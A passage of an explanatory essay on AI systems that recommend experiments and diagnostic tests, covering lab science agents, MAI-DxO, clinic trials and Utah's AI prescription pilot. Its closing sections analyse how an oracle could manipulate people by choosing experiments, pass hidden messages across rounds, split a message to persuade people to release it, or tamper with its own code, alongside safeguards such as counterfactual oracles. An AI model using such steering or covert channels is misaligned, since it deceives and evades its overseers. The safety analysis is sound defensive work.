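*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Robin paper, describes a system of the same name that takes a dataset and a research objective, then alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. The system chooses each analysis in light of earlier ones, so it is an agent inside the computer, but it proposes no experiments and works only with existing measurements. Its designers report seven discoveries, three of which reproduced earlier findings by human researchers. Outside scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, so a reader would have to find about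 20 errors in a report with 100 statements.

| System and project | Who chose what to test | Who ran the experiments | Times results went back to the AI | What the tests confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Experts, from its proposals | People | None described | 3 of 5 drugs active in a dish |
| Robin, eye disease | People, following its ranking in the first set | People | 3 | Ripasudil increases uptake in cultured cells |
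| Virtual Lab, nanobodies | Scoring software that the models selected | People | 0 | 2 of 92 designs bind better to recent variants |
| Kosmos, seven projects | Kosmos, for analyses only | Nobody; it used existing data | No new experiments | 3 of 7 findings match earlier human work |

None of these projects needed more than a few rounds of laboratory testing. Their success rates are not comparable, because finding a drug that affects cells in a dish is a very different task from finding a protein that binds to two versions of a virus.

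### How much the experts contributed

Suppose Co-Scientist proposes 30 drugs, six of which would work. Five chosen at random would include one success on average. If experts choose five and get three successes, they have tripled the success rate and deserve much of the credit. But the published result is also consistent with 18 of the 30 drugs working, in which case five chosen at random would include three successes on average.

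Scientists also contribute judgment in less obvious ways. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that researchers regularly direct Co-Scientist as it works, and that the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers are largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. When specialists choose this kind of question, they make the search much easier before it begins.

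Robin is a better test of an AI's own ranking, because the researchers took the first five drugs directly from the top of its list. Even so, its developers wrote the instructions for the language model that judged the drugs with help from another language model, which they gave experts' comparisons to imitate. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Experts who saw the same pair twice chose the same drug only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The judge did so 88% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge's choices were accurate, but experts who often reverse their choices can't be adding much information on close calls.

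To settle the question, a laboratory could divide its tests at random among the AI's top choices, the experts' choices from the AI's list, and drugs the experts proposed themselves. It would need about 80 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%. The leukaemia result is based on five tests and Robin's on fifteen.

### When specialists carried out the ideas

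The best evidence against trusting proposals that merely look good comes from AI research. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human specialists. For a later study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas of both kinds and assigned each researcher one at random. AI ideas went to 24 of them and human ideas to 19. The researchers ran the experiments and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from.

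*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the written idea and the finished project:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The scale runs from 1 to 10, so these are large drops. On expected effectiveness, the AI ideas began well ahead of the human ideas, at 6.00 against 4.83, and finished behind, at 4.13 against 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas were overrated as proposals, but not that they were worse than the human ideas in the end. Reviewers can see whether a method worked once a project is finished, but they have to guess when they read a proposal. That was true for the human ideas too, yet their scores barely moved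 on three of the four measures.

One likely cause is the way the system chose its ideas. It generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If a judge sometimes mistakes a well-described idea for a good one, choosing winners from a large pool will select for those mistakes. A human specialist who writes up one idea has far fewer chances to benefit from such a mistake. Co-Scientist and Robin also rank by tournament, so they may have the same weakness.

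The study was limited to 43 projects in language-model research, each carried out by one person, and the ideas came from a model that was already old by 2026. It also tested only a single round, so the researchers didn't return any results to the AI and ask for a better idea. A recommending oracle should gain most from such feedback, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists as a question it leaves open.

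The findings also complicate the claim that human selection explains the medical successes. Unlike the leukaemia experts, the researchers who carried out the ideas could not discard weak ones. But the expert reviewers had favoured the AI ideas before anyone tried them, so choosing what to test by their scores would have led to many disappointing results. Experts may be better at picking drugs, since they often know a drug's side effects and the dose patients tolerate, but nobody seems to have measured this for Co-Scientist.

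### Cheap proposals and scarce tests

Google DeepMind argues that AI has made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap, while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that in most fields the gap is growing. The company has a stake in this claim, since it develops Co-Scientist and is investing in automated laboratories. But Robin's developers offer some support for it. They estimate that Robin reduced the time needed to prepare an experiment from over 300 hours to under two, AACR reports. The cells in Robin's experiments still had to cover the bottom of their dish and then grow for another seven days before anyone could test a drug on them. If the laboratory work takes four weeks in all, then at 40 hours a week the whole project shrinks from about eleven and a half weeks to about four. Nearly all of the remaining time is testing, so preparing the experiment even faster would save almost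 nothing more.

Proposals also take time to read. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on the tenth page can invalidate a whole report, and it may take a specialist to spot it.

Testing in bulk can help when many proposals share one cheap test, but not when each needs its own mouse colony or clinical trial. Robin's researchers used plates with 96 wells. At three wells per drug, all 30 of the first candidates would have fitted on one plate, with six wells left for controls. The laboratory would have had to buy 25 more drugs, but it would have found out whether the ranking was any good.

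Ranking an AI's proposals more accurately can help a laboratory more than generating more of them. Suppose the proposals' true quality follows a bell curve and the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with it. The top-scoring proposal out of 100 will then be, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations better than the mean. Generating 10,000 proposals raises this only to about 1.15, while doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 1.5 with just 100 proposals.

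Ranking hypotheses by how likely they are to be true can put the wrong tests first, even if the ranking is accurate. Ranking tests by value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning the result before making it, can give a very different order. Suppose a company must decide whether to develop a drug. Success is worth $500,000, failure costs $100,000, and a laboratory test would show which to expect.

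| Chance that the drug works | Best decision without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Develop it | $10,000 |
| 30% | Develop it | $70,000 |
| 5% | Drop it | $25,000 |

Testing the most promising drug is the least valuable, because the company would almost certainly develop it anyway. The time each test takes also matters. If the 30% drug takes ten working days to test and the 5% drug takes one, testing the 5% drug provides $25,000 of value per day, while testing the 30% drug provides only $7,000. A laboratory that is short of bench time should therefore test the 5% drug first.

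This calculation needs probabilities, but a tournament only ranks the proposals. Natarajan regards reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on past experiments, and it gave much better probabilities than leading language models. This suggests that laboratories could improve the rankings by keeping records of every proposal they test, including the failures. They would also need to test a few low-ranked proposals each month to find good ones that were ranked too low.

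## Medical systems that recommend the next diagnostic test

A doctor seeing a feverish patient can ask another question, examine the patient, order a test, start treatment or stop. Each answer may change which of these is best, so the doctor has to keep choosing, a process called sequential diagnosis. It follows the same loop as laboratory research, except that the patient may get worse while waiting for a result, and the tests can do harm. An AI that only tells the doctor which test to order next is a recommending oracle.

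### When a test is worth ordering

A test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this idea into two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the treatment decision on the result.

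Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Without a test, treatment is worthwhile when p is above H/(B + H). Now add a test with sensitivity Se (the share of sick patients it detects), specificity Sp (the share of healthy patients it clears) and a cost R, which includes any harm it does. If the doctor treats only patients who test positive, the expected benefit is

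p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − R.

The testing threshold is the value of p at which this equals zero, the benefit of doing nothing. The test-treatment threshold is the value at which it equals the benefit of treating everyone. Solving for p gives

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + R) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − R) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B).

Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of disease, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have the disease, and 270 of them test positive. Of the 700 without the disease, 70 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability to 270/340, or 79%, and a negative one lowers it to 30/660, or 4.5%.

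These are large changes, but their value depends on the treatment. Suppose treatment saves four days of illness in a patient who has the disease and causes one day of side effects in a patient who doesn't. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 20%. Without the test, doctors should treat all 1,000 patients, for a net gain of 500 days. With it, they would treat only the 340 who test positive, for a net gain of 1,010 days. The test is worth ordering if its combined cost, risk and discomfort are equivalent to less than about half a day of illness per patient. If they are equivalent to a tenth of a day, the two thresholds are 5% and 62%.

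If the treatment instead saves only one day and causes three days of side effects, it is worthwhile only above 75%. A positive result still changes the decision, but the net gain is 60 days per 1,000 patients, or about an hour and a half each. That gain might not justify even a cheap test. If treatment is worthwhile only above 85%, neither result changes the decision, so the test has no value.

This is value of information applied to a single patient, so it depends on how much that patient minds the side effects and the test.

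### From Pathfinder to language models

Programs have recommended diagnostic steps for more than half a century. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, trace the approach to a 1968 program for kidney disease. Examples from the 1980s include Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose diseases from tissue samples, and QMR (Quick Medical Reference), which covered hundreds of diseases in internal medicine. Experts had to specify how strongly each finding was associated with each disease, and Nori and colleagues say this work was a major obstacle to wider use of such programs.

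Language models learn many of these associations from text, which removes much of the work, but the probabilities are no longer written down where an expert can check them. Eric Horvitz, who worked on Pathfinder, also helped develop MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for sequential diagnosis.

### How Microsoft tested MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

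A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file but reveals only what each request would produce in a hospital. It describes a scan only if someone orders it, and it rejects vague requests. Many requests were for results that the published case didn't mention. At first, the Gatekeeper replied that these were unavailable, but this showed which requests departed from the original doctors' workup, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as potential problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

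Another model compared each final diagnosis with the published one. The researchers also added up the costs, counting $300 for each visit and using a large US health system's 2023 prices for the tests.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks for errors. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

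| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes the best result as more than four times the accuracy of experienced physicians. But those physicians were all generalists, and they worked without search engines, language models or other online medical information. The researchers banned these mainly because the cases are online and a search might have found the answers. In ordinary practice, a generalist with a puzzling case could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians also spent only about 12 minutes on each case. They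 attempted only the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap.

The comparison with physicians also doesn't show who chose better tests. A system that has read about every rare disease could outperform physicians with ordinary tests, because it would recognise more of the results. Comparing MAI-DxO with o3 alone is more informative, since both have the same medical knowledge. With a budget, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 while spending less than a third as much, so most of o3's spending on tests was unnecessary.

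One patient had drunk hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The researchers also ran MAI-DxO on the 56 newest cases with only one question or test per turn, instead of several. Adapting after each answer or result cut the average cost by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991, but accuracy was 83.9% either way. A hospital might still prefer to order tests in batches so that patients have blood drawn once instead of several times.

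The Gatekeeper's invented results may make the benchmark easier than diagnosing patients in a hospital. The Gatekeeper has access to the true diagnosis, so the results it invents may be less ambiguous than real findings. In one published transcript, it invented the results of three tests. MAI-DxO first hypothesized an immune disorder, ordered a cheap blood test and dropped that hypothesis when the result was normal. It then ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, and both pointed clearly to another rare disease.

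SDBench also includes no healthy patients, so it can't measure false alarms. If only 1% of patients had the disease in the earlier example, a positive result would raise the probability to 8%. A system that does well on rare diseases could therefore order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

### Test recommendations in African clinics

The best evidence from real clinics concerns simpler systems, which comment on a plan that a health worker has already made. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested one at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers with three years' training saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. For ethical reasons, nobody carried out either plan. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which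 was which.

The health workers changed their choice of tests for 33% of patients. The researchers offered extra testing for three common conditions, so they could check whether these changes were improvements.

| Condition | Plans with a test, before advice | Plans with a test, after advice | Physicians' own plans | Patients with an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
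| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The advice reduced malaria tests, which the health workers greatly overused. But among the 449 patients in the anaemia analysis, it led to about 24 more tests, which would have found about one more case. Testing 24 of the untested patients at random would be expected to find two or three. The physicians did no better at detecting anaemia, so good advice could have helped considerably. The physicians also judged 10.2 tests per 100 patients to be clinically useless after the advice, up from 8.0 before.

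This study tested one round of advice and never returned a result to the model, so it doesn't show how well a system like MAI-DxO would do in the same clinics.

A larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who also have three years' training, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the notes during each visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

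The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or no benefit. The trial's outcomes did not include the number of tests clinicians ordered.

In both countries, people who read the notes afterwards rated the AI-assisted care more favorably than these results would suggest. Academic physicians in Nigeria preferred the AI-assisted plans, and reviewers in Kenya rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes an earlier OpenAI-funded study of nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi, where independent physicians' ratings implied a 16% lower risk of diagnostic errors with a similar tool. Reviewers who see only the notes can't know about symptoms that nobody wrote down, so their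 ratings may partly reflect better record-keeping.

### How often clinicians follow the advice

In Nigeria, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that helped, although they reported that the advice improved care in 95% of cases.

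Kenyan clinicians more often passed up good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Human review also let through a lot of bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. All these figures cover all kinds of advice, so the rates for tests alone may differ.

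If clinicians follow a third of recommendations regardless of quality, an agent that carried out all of them would triple both the benefit and the harm. That would achieve little with the advice given in Nigeria but might help a lot with the red alerts in Kenya. The value of using an agent therefore depends heavily on how good the advice is, and newer models may give better advice than the ones in these studies.

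Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, may explain some of the unused advice. At 3.75 recommendations per patient, a health worker who saw 40 patients a day would have to consider 150. Nobody measured alert fatigue in these studies, but 44% of the Nigerian health workers who answered a survey found the advice too long.

Fear of lawsuits could have the opposite effect. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the share fell to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Doctors who expect juries to think this way may order a recommended test even when they consider it pointless.

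### What automatic ordering would add

The clearest potential gain is in busy emergency departments, where patients often wait hours before anyone orders a test. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care* (Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2022) used records of 77,219 visits to a children's hospital in Toronto to simulate software that orders any of six tests as soon as a nurse has assessed the child. On average, doctors had ordered these tests about 165 minutes after that assessment.

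Singh and colleagues set the software to order a test only when its confidence was fairly high. At this setting, it would have increased the number of tests by 2–12%, depending on the type, but missed most of the children who needed one. They suggest that the software could speed up care in 22.3% of visits, which is the share of patients who had at least one of the six tests. However, at the settings they chose, it would have caught only about a third of these cases, or at most 8% of visits.

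The time saved would also usually be less than 165 minutes. Suppose a doctor sees a child 165 minutes after the nurse does and orders a test that takes an hour. The result arrives 225 minutes after the nurse saw the child. If software had ordered the test when the nurse saw the child, the result would be ready when the doctor arrived, so the child could go home an hour earlier.

A recommending oracle could save nearly as much time if its recommendations went to someone who could act on them immediately. Many hospitals already let nurses order certain tests under written rules. Singh and colleagues object that nurses apply these rules inconsistently and can manage only a limited number of them, but software could alert the nurse when a rule applies. If the nurse took five minutes to approve each order, an hour-long test would take about 8% longer.

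Someone also has to carry out the order. A small child may need a catheter to give a urine sample, and a parent has to agree to it. MAI-DxO's biopsy would have required a needle deep in the abdomen, so someone would have had to explain the risks to a real patient, who could have refused. Software that orders such a test automatically would save only the few seconds it takes to press a button, unless the hospital also stopped asking for consent.

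The person at the bedside also collects information that the software needs. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms that physicians had noted instead of those the health workers had noted, its advice improved. But the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing symptoms were not the main problem.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

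The closest existing case to automatic test ordering is in Utah, where software can renew prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported the start of the project in January. A patient answers questions from Doctronic's chatbot, and if the software finds no problem, it sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy. According to Dinsmore & Shohl's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026), the project covers about 190 common drugs. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the software acts alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

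A 2024 state law, Senate Bill 149, makes this possible by letting officials sign agreements not to enforce certain rules against a company while it tests an AI service, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In October 2026, Utah announced three more such projects, for exercise plans, prescription refills and acne drugs. As these accounts describe them, none of the projects lets software order a diagnostic test.

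Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, who worries that AI prescriptions are the start of a slippery slope towards diagnostic tests.

A draft law that Utah officials published in November 2026 could allow software to order diagnostic tests before a clinician reviews them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines a "directive" system as one that takes a clinical action before a clinician reviews it, under an approved written protocol. Software that orders a blood test when a patient arrives would probably qualify. It would need an agreement like Doctronic's, and whoever controlled it could be sued for malpractice as if they were a health care provider. If the software only recommended the test and a clinician acted on a mistaken recommendation, the law would presume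 that the clinician had met the standard of care. A patient could rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error.

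## How recommended experiments can influence the people who run them

If software recommends a blood test and a doctor orders it instead of a scan, the doctor learns only what the blood test can show. The recommendation therefore influences what the doctor believes and does next, even if the test result is accurate and every statement about it is true.

### The prosecutor's choice of investigation

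In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how strong this influence can be. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can't lie or hide a result, but he chooses the investigation.

The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

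| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfectly accurate | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and draws the right conclusion from it. The investigation provides 0.28 bits of information about each defendant, but its value of information to the judge is zero because the judge gets no more verdicts right than without it.

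No investigation could do better for the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after an investigation must average to the 30% they started from. If the judge ends up at least 50% sure of guilt for a share c of defendants, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c is at most 60%. The same limit applies to any number of investigations, even if the prosecutor chooses each one in light of the last and stops when he likes.

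This limit assumes that the judge and the prosecutor start from the same 30%, and that the judge has no other evidence, knows the investigation's error rates and updates correctly. It also assumes that the prosecutor can design any investigation but must commit to it before seeing the result. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminated the innocent, the prosecutor could use one that incriminated everybody and get everybody convicted. This matters for oracles because the people who run an experiment may rely on the AI to tell them the experiment's error rates.

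Suppose a company that sells cooling systems offers breweries a free oracle. A brewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the cooling is failing and will replace it if that probability reaches 50%. The oracle could double the company's sales, compared with a perfect test, by recommending a test with the same error rates as the prosecutor's investigation, and it would never have to make a false statement. FAR.AI's summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes his proposed system as one that may withhold knowledge but won't lie, a standard the prosecutor also meets.

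### Rival investigators and fixed protocols

A rival can weaken the prosecutor's influence. Suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests on the 60 defendants who are each 50% likely to be guilty. A test that proves the guilt of a few would leave the others slightly below 50%, so the judge would acquit them. The prosecutor would then want another test on those defendants. If both sides can keep ordering tests of any kind, one of them can always gain from another test until the truth is known, and the conviction rate is then 30%.

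This works because the two sides want opposite things. Two prosecutors would both be happy with a 60% conviction rate. Similarly, asking a second copy of the oracle for a recommendation provides little protection, because it probably has the same biases.

The judge could also fix the protocol in advance. If every defendant had to take a test that was right 90% of the time, the judge would convict 34% of them and get 90% of verdicts right. But a laboratory that fixes all its experiments in advance can't adapt them to results. It could instead fix the rule for choosing them, such as always picking the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Under this rule, the judge would choose the 90% test, which provides 0.46 bits, over the prosecutor's investigation. People can check such a choice only if they have a reliable source for the experiments' error rates.

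### How much a choice can signal

Suppose an oracle can only pick from a list of 32 experiments. Each pick conveys at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so twenty rounds convey at most 100 bits, about as much as twelve typed characters. If the oracle can also write free text, a single 100-word explanation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry up to about 1,300 bits. But a person may need that explanation to judge whether the experiment makes sense.

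The limit applies only to how much the oracle can signal, so a single pick could still cause a disaster if one of the 32 experiments would release a dangerous organism. People therefore need to check the experiments on the list as well as its length.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "low-bandwidth" oracle. Its designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, such as persuading people to release the system, and allow only shorter answers. But answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. If 5 bits is the longest safe message and a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), the designers might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message. They recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, and never rewarding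 an oracle for what happens in later rounds.

A recommended experiment is hard to check because nobody sees what the alternatives would have shown. For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random one from the same list and rewarding the oracle based on the difference between their results. A laboratory could do this with experiments, but it would need to run twice as many.

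### Where a motive could come from

A random number generator choosing from the same 32 experiments would also produce 5 bits a round, but it wouldn't steer anyone towards a particular outcome. An oracle is more dangerous if its training has given it a reason to prefer some outcomes over others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is associated with the worry that an oracle might try to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues discussed this in 2025 as a danger for any AI that maximises its accuracy over the long term. For example, a brewery's oracle would make better temperature forecasts if the brewer stopped experimenting with temperature, so it might recommend experiments on something else. Scoring each forecast separately removes much of this incentive, because the oracle then gains nothing from making later forecasts easier.

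Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This may be true for almost any goal, because the tool is itself one of their most powerful resources. This might not be explicit in the plan, which might simply lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

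One commenter replied that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on. Someone answered that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool but not the contents of the plan. Another commenter objected that the argument concerned an undefined system and ignored generations of tools that had not turned themselves into agents. Someone in the thread conceded that the real question was how far a toy example applied to the real world.

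An oracle that only makes recommendations needs no hidden motive to suggest that people let it run web searches itself. If a search takes two seconds and relaying it through a human takes five minutes, that may be the most useful recommendation. People can keep such proposals out by limiting the oracle to a list of experiments, but they may well have the same idea without its help.

Predictions can also influence events when the AI making them has no motive to do so. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a difficult measurement will succeed. The technicians give up after two attempts if it predicts failure, but keep trying until the measurement works if it predicts success. Either forecast would come true, so rewarding accuracy doesn't favor one over the other.

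### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to solve this problem with a "counterfactual" oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone. An automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. In symbols, the reward is

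R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest forecast. The oracle can't earn anything by influencing readers, because it earns rewards only when there are none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when people could read them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle doesn't influence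 profits to make its forecasts accurate, but its published forecasts are wrong because publishing them changes profits.

The design is awkward for recommending experiments because if nobody reads a recommendation, nobody runs the experiment, and there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. A laboratory could avoid this problem by having the oracle forecast the results of experiments it already plans to run, and using those forecasts to decide what to do next.

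Even then, the oracle would learn slowly, because it learns only from hidden answers. A laboratory that ran four assays a month and hid 1% of the oracle's answers about them would get one training example about every two years. The laboratory would also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. Otherwise the first oracle might predict what would happen if people read the second one's answer.

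*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but it relies on the AI's model of a world that nobody observes.

### The 2025 safeguards for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking their proposed Scientist AI about a world where its answer has no effect. A second copy of the system could then assess whether showing people the answer would cause harm. The researchers also propose three other safeguards.

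They want every question to have a single correct answer. Given the data and a starting set of beliefs, an event has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose a more influential one. The exception is a question with an impossible premise, for which any probability is equally valid, and they want the system to reject such questions. They accept that a real neural network would only approximate the correct answers.

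Even if the correct probabilities are unique, the best experiment to recommend may not be. If two experiments are each expected to provide half a bit of information, the calculation favours neither. The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues propose would pick each of them half the time, but people would struggle to detect a slight bias in its picks. It would be safer to have the AI publish the expected information gains and let ordinary software make the random choice. The AI could then influence the choice only by getting the gains wrong or by leaving experiments out.

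The second safeguard is that the system keeps no memory between queries, which should stop it from pursuing a plan across them. But the record of past experiments carries information forward. If the oracle picks from 32 experiments each round and the next query includes its earlier picks, each round can pass up to 5 bits to the next. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent might infer its situation from details in a query, and suggest leaving out any reference to the AI. Having separate software make the random choice of experiment would also make the record much less useful for passing messages.

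The third safeguard excludes tampering from the experiments that the system considers. Otherwise, an AI that values information might propose interfering with the source of that information, for example by altering its own code. Deciding what counts as tampering is difficult, because some changes to a source of information, such as recalibrating a thermometer, are good practice. Experiments can also do harm without tampering, as switching off the cooling in every tank would ruin the beer even though it would be very informative.

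### The July 2026 safety case

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a Scientist AI trained in the right way would probably not develop hidden goals. Training would use a fixed dataset and would never reward the system for what happened after people read its answers. Developers also couldn't choose between versions of the system by comparing the outcomes of their use. The system could still predict the effects of its own answers, but training would not favour one effect over another.

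In one example, a marker moves one step left or right each round, with odds that depend on the published forecast. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right is exactly correct once published. A predictor could therefore steer the marker from 0 to +10 in an average of twenty rounds by forecasting 75% every time, and no check of its accuracy would reveal anything wrong.

Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of steering with a condition they call consequence-invariance. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so if a predictor that meets the condition pulls the marker towards +10 on one side, it must pull equally towards −10 on the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect against a pull towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It also doesn't prevent a predictor from pushing the marker further in whichever direction it has already drifted, so the condition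 offers no protection here if both ends are disasters.

They require the training process to meet this condition, but not every predictor that it produces along the way. Their main theorem therefore limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, where predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

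These numbers are invented, and how reassuring the theorem is depends on the real values. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the system to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct reward for causing harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments to test them.

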